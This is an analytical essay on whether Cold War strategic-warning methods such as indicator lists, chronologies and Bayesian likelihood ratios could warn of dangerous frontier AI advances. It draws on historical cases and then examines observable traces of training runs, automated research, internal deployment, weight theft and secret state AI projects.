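# Does Cold War strategic warning doctrine fit frontier AI development?

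## How Cold War warning against military attack worked

Strategic warning is a judgment that a serious hostile action or danger is becoming probable, given to leaders early enough for them to act. The United States set up a permanent effort to produce such judgments after the Second World War, when its main fear was a surprise attack by the Soviet Union or a Soviet ally. Analysts developed a method called indications and warning. They listed the steps they expected to precede an attack, watched for them, and judged what the observed steps meant together.

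It is unclear whether the same method could warn governments of dangerous advances in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An army preparing to fight moves troops and supplies on a government's orders. By contrast, companies build most frontier AI and publish some of their progress, and the work does not result from a single hostile decision. People may discover some dangerous capabilities only after a company has released a system.

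Warning about frontier AI treats the technology as the source of the danger. This differs from using AI as a tool to warn of dangers from foreign states and political upheaval, although the two share a vocabulary. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, studied how AI tools might help American and British analysts foresee coups, invasions and other political shocks. They found that no system could yet do so reliably, and they urged both governments to start by repairing their data.

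### The Watch Committee and its staff

The fullest account of the Cold War method is a textbook by Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst who specialized in strategic warning from 1949 until she retired. She wrote it for classified use in the early 1970s, and a shortened public edition, *Anticipating Surprise*, appeared in 2002. Grabo (2002) traces the discipline to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, which discredited the idea that wars begin with a declaration or other customary notice. Long-range weapons then made surprise attacks even more dangerous.

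Intelligence services had practiced many of the techniques during the Second World War, but warning became its own specialty only in the late 1940s, with the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. According to Grabo's 1987 pamphlet *Warning Intelligence*, the North Korean attack on South Korea in June 1950 caught the agencies largely by surprise, and within weeks an interagency group, soon named the Watch Committee, was meeting every week. It reported to the heads of intelligence and to policy officials. The National Indications Center, a full-time staff drawn from several agencies, worked solely on the committee's research.

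That last arrangement was deliberate, because analysts who write the daily reports rarely have time to go back to an odd item from two months earlier. They have to keep up with the newest material, and in a crisis they also face many briefings and questions. The warning staff's job was to go back to those older items. Most of its periodic reports ended in a negative judgment, which Grabo defended as a kind of insurance that someone had looked at every possible sign.

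The committee lasted until 1975, after which responsibility passed to a single national intelligence officer for warning. The director of national intelligence abolished that post in 2011, after policymakers had gradually come to prefer short-term notice of specific events (Kimmelman, 2017, *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence*).

### Terms and limits

Grabo regretted that strategic warning had no single accepted definition. Specialists used the term for the earliest warning the system could give, sometimes weeks or months ahead. It was a judgment that military action was probable at some time in the future, whether or not it was imminent. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is under way or about to begin, such as a front-line commander gets from radar. The 1987 pamphlet distinguishes the two by whether leaders have time for countermeasures, and tactical warning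 leaves them almost none. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20–21 August 1968, and Grabo asks, without answering, whether a warning issued early in the afternoon of 20 August would have been strategic or tactical.

She distinguished more strictly between indicators and indications. An indicator is a step that an adversary is expected to take, or might take, before the feared event. An indication is evidence that the step is being taken. For example, "Calls up reservists" on a list is an indicator, while a report that reservists in some district have left for their units is an indication. Almost anything can be an indication, including a photograph, a diplomatic note, or the absence of something that should be there.

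Grabo taught a method for warning of military action by a foreign power. She restricted "warning intelligence" to armed action by hostile states against the United States or its allies, conflicts that such states might join, significant military action between other countries, and terrorism. She thought coups and assassinations were nearly unforeseeable, since a handful of people, sometimes one, can plot them in secret. By 1987 officials also wanted warning of oil shocks, drug trafficking and cheating on arms control treaties. Grabo acknowledged these demands and suggested leaving them mostly to experts in each field.

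### From the list to the policymaker

American agencies began drawing up indicator lists in about 1948. They reasoned that any country preparing for war must at least supply its forces, move or alert them, and give the order to attack, and that it will probably do much more. Grabo tells compilers to draw on logic and long precedent, on the doctrine of the particular state, and on how that state behaved in its latest war or crisis. She preferred crises that had ended in fighting, because when a crisis ends without it, it is unclear which of the observed steps were preparations for war. As a result, the lists are a better reflection of buildups that led to attack than of buildups that did not.

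The lists grew so long that mobilization alone could take up a dozen entries. Mobilization means calling up, equipping and moving forces and supplies to make a peacetime army ready to fight. For a time compilers also sorted the entries into long-range, intermediate and short-range steps. They gave this up because real crises did not follow that order. A step expected in the final days might come months early, or a government in a hurry might take every step in less than a week. Compilers also dropped some very slow preparations, such as a program to build large numbers of submarines, because they were of little help in judging whether a war was coming.

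Even a major war would involve only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and collectors could expect to see even fewer of them. Grabo writes that ticking off items has never produced a warning. She thought the main benefit of the lists might come from writing them, because that forced analysts to study how a particular enemy goes to war.

An analyst also needed to know what was normal. Grabo estimated that things are normal about 95 percent of the time, so an office that reported every day that nothing unusual was happening would nearly always be right, even without evidence. To spot the exceptions, analysts needed background knowledge of mobilization laws, alert procedures and past exercises. If a country's law let it hold reservists for only three months in peacetime, holding them longer might point to a secret wartime decree. A drop in activity could also be a warning sign, because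 armies that expect to fight tend to cancel routine training and recall their units to base.

Collectors then searched for the listed steps, presuming that the adversary was hiding them. Grabo estimated that from day to day they saw only a very small part of what was happening. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops and the equipment for whole missile regiments to Cuba, and no rumor of the movement inside Soviet territory reached the West. American analysts noticed something unusual only because the force had to travel by sea.

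Grabo's favorite tool was a chronology, because evidence arrived late and out of order. The analyst entered each possible sign under the day it happened, not the day it was reported. The analyst also included doubtful rumors, marked as doubtful, and American or allied moves that might have provoked a reaction. The chronology could show that seemingly unconnected actions had started at about the same time. "While not all anomalies lead to crises," Grabo writes, "all crises are made up of anomalies." The chronology also kept earlier signs in view. New signs often thin out in the last ten days or two weeks before an attack, and anyone reading only the latest reports may think the danger is easing.

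Warning analysts had to judge the overall situation from incomplete evidence. This put them at odds with order-of-battle specialists, who tracked an enemy's units, strengths and locations. The specialists would not accept that a unit had moved until they had identified it and confirmed the move, which could take months. A warning analyst who saw a few units mobilizing assumed that others were mobilizing unseen. Grabo knew that this approach would sometimes be wrong, but she defended it because delay in a crisis could be fatal and intelligence had usually underestimated buildups.

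Grabo wanted analysts to ask of each item whether it fitted preparation for war, for peace, for something in between, or for none of these. She mentions Bayes' theorem as a well-known aid to this, but doubts that anyone needed the mathematics. The theorem does make her advice easier to state. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the feared event is coming than if it is not. The analyst's earlier odds multiplied by this ratio give the new odds. A general hardening of a country's foreign policy has a low ratio, because governments harden their policies for many reasons. Grabo's examples of highly specific signs include laying mines in sea approaches and sending prisoner-of-war interrogators to front-line units. If such a sign has a ratio of 20, an analyst who had put the odds of war at 1 to 10 should now put them at 2 to 1. A colleague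 who began at 1 to 100 should still think war unlikely, at 1 to 5.

In a paper that Grabo quotes at length, Frank Denny, who directed the National Indications Center in the early 1960s, supposed that the enemy decides to attack, draws up a plan, and carries out the preparations in it. Analysts work backwards, piecing together the plan from fragments of the preparations and inferring the decision from the plan. But analysts who find the attack inconceivable cannot begin this process, because they will not recognize the activity as preparation.

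This work was wasted if it stayed inside the intelligence agencies. "Warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker," Grabo writes, and he must also know that he has been warned. She told analysts to repeat their warnings and to state plainly what they thought probable. A busy reader may be reassured by a report that the enemy can attack if he chooses, taking it to mean that the enemy has not yet chosen. Warning also had to lead to action. Grabo counts the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950 as a failure, despite a substantial warning from the responsible committee, because no one changed the army's orders.

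She also distrusted consensus. In past crises, she says, the most accurate judgment had often come from a minority within each agency, and adding more people tended to water it down. This advice is hard for officials to follow because they cannot tell in advance which minority to believe. Her examples also give much less prominence to dissenters who predicted attacks that never came.

### Capabilities and intentions

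An old military precept holds that intelligence should estimate what an enemy can do, not what he intends to do. This suits a field commander, who has to be ready for anything the opposing force can attempt. Grabo thought it inadequate for a national government, because presidents and legislators want to know what will happen. After a surprise, they complain that nobody warned them, and rarely that intelligence miscounted the enemy's forces.

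She also rejected the idea that capabilities are easy to assess. Supplies are hard to count, morale and leadership are harder to judge, and in the 1950s the United States considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force. Intentions can be clearer than capabilities. During the Vietnam War, analysts had little doubt that North Vietnam meant to supply its troops in the South through Laos, but they struggled to estimate how much got through.

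She herself thought analysts should infer intentions from capabilities. An extraordinary buildup of force, she argues, is "often the single most important and valid indication of intent." A government that calls up half a million reservists or moves whole divisions across the country disrupts its own economy, and it could bluff with less disruption. She gives the example of the Allied forces massed in Britain in the spring of 1944, suggesting that it would have been absurd for the German high command to doubt that anyone could judge their purpose.

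Grabo allows for exceptions. A buildup may be defensive, so she asks whether it exceeds what the area's defense could reasonably require. An attacker may also get what he wants without fighting. The United States did not bomb the missile sites in Cuba in 1962, but she thinks that it was likely to and that the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles for that reason. This argument is plausible, but it makes her claim harder to test, because when a buildup ends in a concession, an analyst who predicted an attack and one who thought the buildup was meant only to apply pressure can both say they were right.

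### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In the spring and summer of 1968, the Soviet Union was trying to get Alexander Dubček's Communist government in Czechoslovakia to abandon its reforms. American analysts had plenty of information, much of it reliable. They also had a precedent in the Soviet suppression of the 1956 Hungarian revolt. Studies of that episode had attracted little interest for a decade but were suddenly in demand.

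On 7 and 8 May, some of the Soviet units that would later invade Czechoslovakia mobilized and moved to its border, where they waited for more than three months. One regiment reportedly received its basic load of ammunition on 9 May, a step one would expect just before combat. American intelligence missed the call-up of reservists that had brought these units up to strength. In June, Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, ostensibly for an exercise named Sumava. Grabo thinks estimates of their number were very likely too low.

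The main buildup began after mid-July. At the height of the harvest, the Soviet army requisitioned trucks and their civilian drivers to shuttle supplies to forward bases. American analysts recognized the mobilization largely because the Soviet Union had announced it as a "rear services exercise."

In the last days of July, Soviet divisions also began to cross into Poland. The first news came mostly from tourists and other travelers, about half a dozen of whom reported heavy troop movements at the road crossings within two or three days. Western observers then located two assembly areas, north and south of Warsaw, but could not enter them. Warning analysts were ready to report that a substantial force was arriving, but order-of-battle specialists held back because they had no unit names. Poland normally housed two Soviet divisions. The number eventually proved to be 11 or 12, more than even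 the warning analysts would have accepted in early August.

By about 1 August most of the combat units bound for Czechoslovakia had reached their positions, and the intelligence agencies judged them highly ready to invade. When several days passed and nothing happened, concern eased, which Grabo regards as a plain error. Supplies were still moving forward, and Moscow did not announce the end of its "exercise" until 10 August, so the force was probably less ready on 1 August than the agencies had believed and was becoming more ready while they relaxed. The invasion came on 20 August.

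Analysts could see the troops but disagreed about what they were for. Grabo recorded in a study written later that year that her colleagues were already divided in mid-July, before most of the buildup. Some believed that the Soviet Union had matured since 1956 and would not sacrifice its international image and its improving relations with the United States. They tended to see each new deployment as more pressure on Prague. Others believed that Moscow could not tolerate the loss of Czechoslovakia and would use force if it had to, and they saw the same deployments as preparations to do so.

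Grabo's criticism of the doubters amounts to saying that they misjudged the likelihood ratio. They treated the largest concentration of Soviet combat power since the Second World War as equally likely whether the Soviets planned an invasion or a show of force. Evidence with that likelihood ratio, which is one, gives no reason to change an estimate. Grabo found the supplies most telling because she could see no need for the supply effort except an actual invasion, whereas the divisions on the border might conceivably have been there to frighten the Czechoslovak leaders.

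She took part in this dispute and wrote about it after events had proved her side right. She concedes that the uncertainty of a crisis is easy to forget afterwards. The doubters also had some evidence for their view, since Soviet units had stood at the border since May without attacking, which was also consistent with a campaign of pressure. Their case weakened through late July as trucks were withdrawn from the harvest.

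There was also too much material to pass upward, so a number of important items apparently never reached senior officials. Many current reports repeated the Soviet word "exercise" as though it described what the troops were doing, and some studies still used it after the invasion.

The mistake did little harm to the United States and its allies, since the invasion posed no military threat to them and called for no military response. American analysts afterwards refined their indicator lists for the Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact, using what they had learned that summer about how the Soviet army mobilized and supplied itself.

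## What the method assumes about the thing it watches

The Cold War method suited armies because armies about to attack share certain features. Grabo stated some of these and assumed others. Six seem to matter for frontier AI, and each is an assumption that could be wrong.

### Six assumptions

The method assumes that somebody hostile has made a decision. Grabo writes that "actions flow from decisions, not decisions from actions," and complains that analysts keep forgetting this in a crisis. Her chronologies relied on this principle. If one showed that the first secret call-up of reservists coincided with a change in propaganda, a single decision probably lay behind both, and other steps were likely to follow. She knew that leaders often decide in stages and order some measures only as a contingency. Her reasoning also assumes that the state acts as a unit. She thought it a serious error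 to study an army's moves apart from its government's political aims, at least where the government firmly controls the army.

The method also assumes that the attacker cannot act without preparing first. On 13 August 1961, the Soviets and East Germans closed the border between East and West Berlin, a step that needed little visible preparation. Western intelligence had better sources in East Berlin than anywhere else in the communist world, yet the closure surprised it almost completely. The indications pointed to a milder step, cutting Berlin off from the rest of East Germany. Grabo often blamed surprises on people who would not believe their indications, but in this case she found hardly any that they had ignored. Nuclear missiles are a graver exception, because a state that has them could in theory strike with almost no visible preparation. Grabo reports that few analysts expected such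 an attack to come without other military or political signs. Their view rests on how leaders would probably behave, since the missiles could be launched without any such signs.

The preparations must also be too expensive to make just for show. Grabo's claim that a great buildup reveals intent depends on this, since she argues that states do not ordinarily pay for one "without the expectation or intention of using it." Her argument is weaker if the preparations pay for themselves in peacetime, because a state would then have a reason to make them whatever it intended.

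Preparations stand out only if there is a stable normal level of activity. Grabo held that real preparations for war include activities that are rarely if ever seen in peacetime, because exercises rehearse only parts of a plan, often on a small scale. She also thought that armies follow their doctrine closely. If a unit's mobilization plan calls for trucks from a local enterprise, the unit will very probably take them before it fights. This regularity helps analysts notice a change, but it can also lead them to think that change is impossible. In the mid-1950s, a supervisor of political intelligence spent weeks resisting the judgment that the Soviet Union was preparing to export arms to the Middle East. He reasoned that because it had never exported arms outside the communist world, it never would.

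The method also assumes a recognizable event at the end. Grabo called warning a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute "until it is too late." With an invasion, that moment eventually arrives, and analysts can then work out which steps came before it. Grabo advised analysts to concentrate on whether an attack was coming and to avoid predicting the day. She cites a study by Barton Whaley of 162 military operations with a planned starting date, of which about 44 percent began late and 5 percent early. Hitler is said to have postponed his 1940 attack on Western Europe 29 times. Her advice makes sense only if people agree on what counts as an attack.

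Finally, the method assumes that someone has a response ready. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, takes four steps from the scholar Thomas Mahnken: collectors must observe the enemy's action, analysts must interpret it correctly, decision-makers must choose to act, and the action they choose must be the right one. A plan that waits for "unambiguous" warning also requires people to agree on what that would look like. At a planning session Copple attended, American officers argued about this for more than 90 minutes and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Copple recommends writing plans that take effect on ambiguous warning.

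### Why a call-up of reservists is informative

These assumptions help to explain why some military signs have such high likelihood ratios. Written as a formula, Bayes' theorem is:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack in the next few months at 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that armies call up reservists in 80 percent of the periods that lead to an attack and in 4 percent of comparable periods that do not. A call-up is then 20 times as likely before an attack as otherwise, so seeing one multiplies the odds by 20, to 20 to 49, or a probability of about 29 percent.

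Now suppose another analyst is watching for a dangerous advance in AI, also with a prior of 2 percent, and learns that a company has placed a large order for chips. Companies place such orders in 60 percent of the periods that lead to a dangerous advance and 40 percent of those that do not. The ratio is only 1.5, so the probability rises to about 3 percent.

The two signs differ most in how often they appear without the event they are meant to warn of. An army that must prepare before it fights will probably call up reservists before an attack, which makes the 80 percent plausible. The figure for call-ups without an attack is only 4 percent because call-ups are expensive and peacetime routine is stable. A company, by contrast, has ordinary business reasons to buy chips.

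The absence of a necessary step is also evidence. If no call-up takes place, the first analyst should multiply the odds of an attack by 20/96, which lowers the probability from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent. But analysts can draw this conclusion only if they would have noticed a call-up, and American intelligence missed the one that preceded the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

The ratios for several signs can be multiplied together only if the signs are independent given the hypothesis. That is, if we suppose that an attack is coming, learning of one sign must not change the probability of another, and the same must hold if we suppose that no attack is coming. Two independent signs with a ratio of 20 each would raise the probability from 2 percent to about 89 percent. Two reports of the same call-up are not independent. Nor are a call-up and a requisition of trucks if a large exercise would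 involve both, because once the call-up has happened, the requisition is fairly likely even without an attack.

Many weak signs can outweigh a strong one if they are independent. Eight chip orders with a ratio of 1.5 each would together outweigh the call-up. But if eight companies are all responding to the same rise in demand for AI services, their orders are closer to one sign than to eight.

### The CIA's trials

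The CIA began to test this arithmetic in the late 1960s, partly because psychologists had found that people make too little of their evidence. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967) describes experiments in which students drew poker chips from one of two boxes. One box held 60 percent red chips and the other 40 percent, so each red chip multiplied the odds in favor of the first box by 1.5 and each blue chip divided them by 1.5. After 12 red and 8 blue chips, the four extra reds give odds of about 5 to 1 for the first box. The students revised their odds in the right direction, but by much less than the theorem justified.

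Test subjects at the University of Michigan did the same with imaginary intelligence reports. When their own judgments of the individual items implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, they typically gave 2 to 1, and when the items implied 19 to 1 for peace, they gave about 6 to 1. The Bayesian procedure was meant to correct this caution. The analyst judges only how likely each item would be under each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule combines the judgments.

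In 1967 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence applied the procedure to the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis. It started with the odds as of January 1962, which it put at 10 to 1 against the Soviets shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. By mid-September the odds were 3 to 1 against, in line with the intelligence estimate published at that time. By the end of the first week of October, about a week before the United States discovered the missiles, the odds were even.

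To avoid double counting, the analysts treated several reports of one event as a single item. If a report might be a fabrication, they reduced its weight by raising its likelihood ratio to the power of its estimated reliability, so a ratio of 1.5 with a reliability of 0.5 would count as about 1.2.

The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. The analysts chose their ratios five years later, when they already knew about the missiles. The starting odds also mattered a lot, because combining the reports left few items of evidence. Between January and October the evidence multiplied the odds by ten, so an analyst who had started at 100 to 1 against would still have been at 10 to 1 against in October. Zlotnick recognized this problem and suggested that analysts might do best to report how far the evidence had shifted the odds.

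Zlotnick's later article, *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, shows how a strong sign can lose its value late in a crisis. Suppose a large country threatens a small neighbor, puts its forces on alert, and then moves troops to the border. The threats and alerts have already ruled out that it will leave its neighbor alone. It will either invade or apply heavy pressure without invading, and it might move troops in either case, so the likelihood ratio of the troop movement is close to one.

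Much the same reasoning led some American analysts to doubt that the Soviet Union would invade Czechoslovakia in 1968. The argument is reasonable, but it fails when the preparations go well beyond what a threat would require. Zlotnick also warns that evidence about a government's policy goes out of date. Soviet assurances in the summer of 1962 that aid to Cuba was defensive could not settle what the Soviet Union would do later, because governments change their minds.

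The CIA also tried the method on a live question. In August 1969 some intelligence officers thought the Soviet Union might soon attack China's nuclear facilities. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that six senior analysts from different offices put the probability of an attack in September at between 20 and 85 percent. Each week they gave a new estimate in the ordinary way. They also listed the events that had influenced them and judged how probable each would be if an attack were coming and if one were not. Fisk's team used these judgments to calculate a second estimate for each analyst.

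The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability stayed below the intuitive one all month and so was more accurate. For the sixth, who had begun at 85 percent, the calculated probability was always higher. This is weak support for the method, since any procedure that lowered most estimates would have looked good in a month without an attack. The case was also difficult because the Soviet Union, according to CNA's *Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, combined offers of negotiation with deliberate hints of a nuclear strike. Those hints would have been likely whether it meant to attack or only to frighten China into talks.

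Fisk found the Bayesian method more useful as a record of why analysts disagreed. He does not claim that it forecasts better. For example, one analyst thought the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing that September had no bearing on the chance of war, while another thought it a strong sign that war would not come. Before the trial, analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. The CIA later applied Bayesian methods to the Middle East, but *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* calls that work less satisfying and less impressive than two other studies in the same program.

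### Korea, 1950

Grabo recalls a meeting at which someone said that indications analysts had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of June 1950 and the Chinese intervention that autumn. A newcomer replied that they could not have done a very good job, because no one had believed them. In Grabo's own account, however, American intelligence admitted that it had not expected the June attack. For at least a year it had received about one report a month that gave a date for a North Korean invasion, and the dates had passed without one. Grabo thinks there was no reason to give the June report more weight than the others. Analysts detected some of the final preparations but took them for exercises.

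The Chinese intervention fits the assumptions much better. China had to move large forces north to Manchuria before it could fight in Korea, and reports of troop trains multiplied through July and August. On 3 October it told the Indian ambassador that it would enter the war if American and United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel. The intelligence agencies were slow to accept this strong evidence. Order-of-battle specialists wanted to identify the units first, and Grabo estimates that they held back warning of the buildup for at least six weeks. Even then, most estimates put the force at half its real size or less.

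The warning committee also made a serious mistake. In the week before UN troops first met Chinese forces on 26 October, it said it was probable, and increasingly so, that China had decided against open intervention. North Korean resistance was collapsing, and the American view was that China would have intervened sooner if it had meant to. By 15 November the committee had changed its mind and given what Grabo calls a substantial warning, but American forces kept advancing until the main Chinese attack on 26 November. Some analysts had read the buildup correctly, but their own committee had rejected their conclusion at a critical moment, so it is only partly true that the analysts were right and nobody believed them.

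### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

Israel's defense depended on reservists, and its plans assumed 48 hours of clear warning to mobilize them. Copple describes a set of beliefs, known as "the Concept," that Israeli intelligence used to decide what to look for. According to the Concept, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking back. Egyptian doctrine also called for a war to begin with a bombing campaign, so the head of Israeli military intelligence watched Egypt's airfields.

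But Egypt had concluded that Israel's air defenses were too strong and had dropped the bombing campaign from its plan. It would instead open the war by sending ground forces across the Suez Canal, so the step that Israel thought had to come first was no longer necessary.

Egypt also led Israeli analysts to see troop surges near the canal as normal by holding yearly exercises there from the late 1960s. About a week before the war, it called up four divisions of reservists for the exercise, then announced that it had released 20,000 men. In the invented example, if such exercises raise the probability of a call-up in a period without an attack from 4 percent to 40 percent, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2. The same call-up then raises the probability of war from 2 percent to only about 4 percent.

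False alarms may have made Israel still more reluctant to act. It had partly mobilized in May 1973, at considerable expense, over a buildup that did not lead to war. In October it did not start calling up reservists until the morning of the 6th, the day Egypt attacked. Under its own plan, it should have started at least two days earlier.

### Ukraine, 2022

The Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 came much closer to the pattern the method was designed for. Russia's leaders could order an invasion, but they had to assemble an army before they could carry it out. Copple writes that American and British intelligence warned their governments three months in advance. Russia had openly stated its desire for Ukrainian territory, and it moved large forces from its central and western military districts toward the border. On 19 February, days before the first bombardment, it was setting up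 field hospitals there. Like the Soviet supply effort of 1968, field hospitals are a telling sign because they add little to a threat but are necessary in a war.

The invasion nevertheless surprised Germany and France because, according to Copple, they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. In Bayesian terms, they had strong evidence but a very low prior. An observer who thought an invasion 2 percent likely would need a combined likelihood ratio of 49 to reach even odds, and one who began at 0.1 percent would need a ratio of 999. The United States and Britain forecast the invasion correctly but did not stop it, so even when the assumptions about the attacker hold, the value of a warning depends on what governments can do with it.

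### A checklist for frontier AI

The six assumptions contribute to warning in different ways, so warning of dangerous AI might still be possible if some of them fail. Weather forecasters, for instance, give useful warnings of storms even though no one decides to send a storm. The table lists what each assumption contributes and what to ask about frontier AI.

| Assumption | What it contributes to warning | Question for frontier AI |
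|---|---|---|
| A hostile actor has made a decision | It gives scattered steps a common cause, so analysts can infer steps they have not seen | Does a dangerous advance follow from anyone's decision, and is that person or group hostile? |
| Certain preparations must come first | It makes the steps likely before the event and their absence reassuring | Which steps can no developer skip? |
| The preparations cost too much to make for other reasons | It keeps the steps rare when no event is coming | Would a company take the same steps for ordinary profit? |
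| Activity has a stable normal level | It lets analysts notice a departure and judge how unusual it is | What is normal when spending and capabilities rise every year? |
| A recognizable event comes at the end | It lets analysts check their forecasts and improve their lists | What would show that the danger had arrived, and would people outside the company see it? |
| Someone has a response ready | It gives leaders a way to use the warning | Who could act, and what could they do in the time available? |

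## Whether there is a hostile decision to detect

Of the six assumptions, the first looks the hardest to carry over to frontier AI. The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The Cold War method infers a decision to attack from the steps that carry it out.
2. Frontier AI advances through the ordinary research of many developers, none of whom decides to bring about a dangerous advance.
3. Analysts therefore have no decision to infer and no day of attack to warn of.

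Grabo's method does rest on the first premise, because the decision to attack linked the steps and gave them a hostile purpose.

The second premise has good support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol, where about 80 officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed advanced AI. Several speakers said that private incentives, more than state strategy, were driving the gains that might shift the balance of power. Speakers also expected the most important capabilities to emerge piecemeal. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, writes that new abilities can surprise even the developers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe a "salami slicing problem." AI development has no unmistakable event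 like a missile launch, so a country watching a rival advance by small steps has no obvious place to draw a line.

But the conclusion is too strong. Even if nobody decides to cause a dangerous advance, developers and governments make large, deliberate choices on the way to one, and some of those choices leave traces. Most of the choices are not hostile, so an analyst who detects one still has to work out whether harm will follow.

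### Six decisions and their traces

A developer creates a model in a training run, a long computation on specialized chips. The largest runs need facilities that are hard to hide. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Outsiders can therefore estimate a developer's computing capacity, but they have more trouble telling what it is for, because the same chips can serve customers. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which American officials see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service.

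Devices that record a data center's power use might help to tell training from other work. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy research group, called such tools immature and estimated that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI. A 2023 executive order required companies to report plans for training runs above 10²⁶ elementary calculations to the US government, but the government reversed the order in January 2025, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts.

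Companies have been open about another decision, to hand AI research over to AI systems. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate it fully by 2028. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support work on ways to "pace" automated development. The best evidence of the handover is inside the companies. It includes how much computing goes to experiments that AI systems designed, how often people review the work, and how many human researchers remain. American law requires companies to disclose almost none of this. Much of what outsiders might see also has an ordinary explanation, since each new generation of models has taken over more research tasks anyway. The handover might consist of hundreds of small delegations, so even the company's managers could not name the day it happened.

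A company may also deploy a finished model only internally, either before releasing it to the public or without ever doing so. Outsiders might notice only a delay, or hear from employees that the internal model is much better than the public one. IFP worries that a widening gap between the two could concentrate power in one company. But a cautious company would also hold back a dangerous model while testing it or giving others time to fix their software. Government restrictions may also explain the delay. IFP reports that the development of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with much stronger cyber capabilities than its predecessors, prompted the US government to restrict deployment.

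Everyone can see when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. By then it is too late to prevent the release, because anyone can copy the weights and the developer cannot recall them. Companies also have ordinary reasons to publish, such as attracting users and supporting open science. Analysts may therefore do better by ignoring the decision and measuring how far imitators trail the best models. According to IFP, Chinese and open-weight models have trailed the frontier by around eight months. IFP therefore expects Chinese organizations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos widely by the end of 2026. The delay could change, but such a forecast gives defenders time to prepare without knowing a particular company's plans.

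Stealing weights is a hostile decision in the full sense, but it requires very little that resembles mobilization. It is closer to the coups that Grabo thought almost impossible to foresee because so few people need to know about them. Wildeford and Delaney judge that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A successful theft may leave no trace, and signs of an intrusion would not show that China was about to steal a model. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, and a spy who wants to know how far a company has got may break into the same systems as one who wants to copy the model.

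Finally, a state may take over its laboratories or merge them. In the United States, the president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use the act to monopolize computing resources and prevent frontier training outside its own project, though whether the act allows this in practice is disputed. An attempt would probably produce contracts, orders and lawsuits, and many researchers would change employers. But a rival could see the merger clearly and still not know whether it was meant to speed up AI development, slow it down or make it safer. Hastings-Woodhouse's own design for a state project, for example, includes mandatory pauses and a board that could refuse to let a training run begin.

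### A secret state project

The Cold War method is most likely to work if a government decides to seek a decisive lead in AI and to conceal the attempt. Such a project would have a single decision behind it and a chain of command to carry it out. It would need chips, electricity, buildings and skilled researchers, and would probably have to divert some of these from profitable work. The Soviet army's requisition of trucks during the 1968 harvest was a significant sign because the harvest needed them, and a government that diverted its best chips from paying customers would be giving a similar sign. Secrecy could also leave traces, for instance if leading scientists stopped publishing.

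An analyst could then look for several of these steps together, because any one of them might have a commercial explanation. A country might import chips that no cloud company rents out, while its best researchers leave their employers and a guarded site draws enough power for a city. These signs would not be independent of one another, but together they would fit a state project much better than ordinary business.

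Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect satellites to easily observe a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. One of the plainest public proposals for such a project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks. Participants in the Capitol discussion were skeptical of the idea. Even so, a Chinese analyst looking for evidence of American intentions could have cited an official document.

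The case weakens if a state can do the work without a separate site. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a government might conceal its data centers or spread training over many of them. It might also leave the work in commercial data centers that still serve customers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. If they are right, an outside observer might have to inspect a country's military and economic secrets to tell the two uses apart. Failing to see a project would then be weak evidence that none existed.

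China is the obvious test case because most American proposals for watching foreign AI are about it. Its government set out its ambitions for the technology in an industrial plan in 2015 and a national AI plan in 2017. Its leading laboratories describe their aims as serving the national goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Arnold writes that the leading firms have close ties to the government and must assist it whenever it asks.

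The Chinese government's public strategy, however, points away from a single race to AGI. The Federation of American Scientists reports that China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries, and participants in its discussion warned against assuming that China and the United States were running the same race. Leading Chinese firms have also increasingly published their models. This would be surprising if China were secretly seeking dominance, although a state could let firms publish some models while it withheld others.

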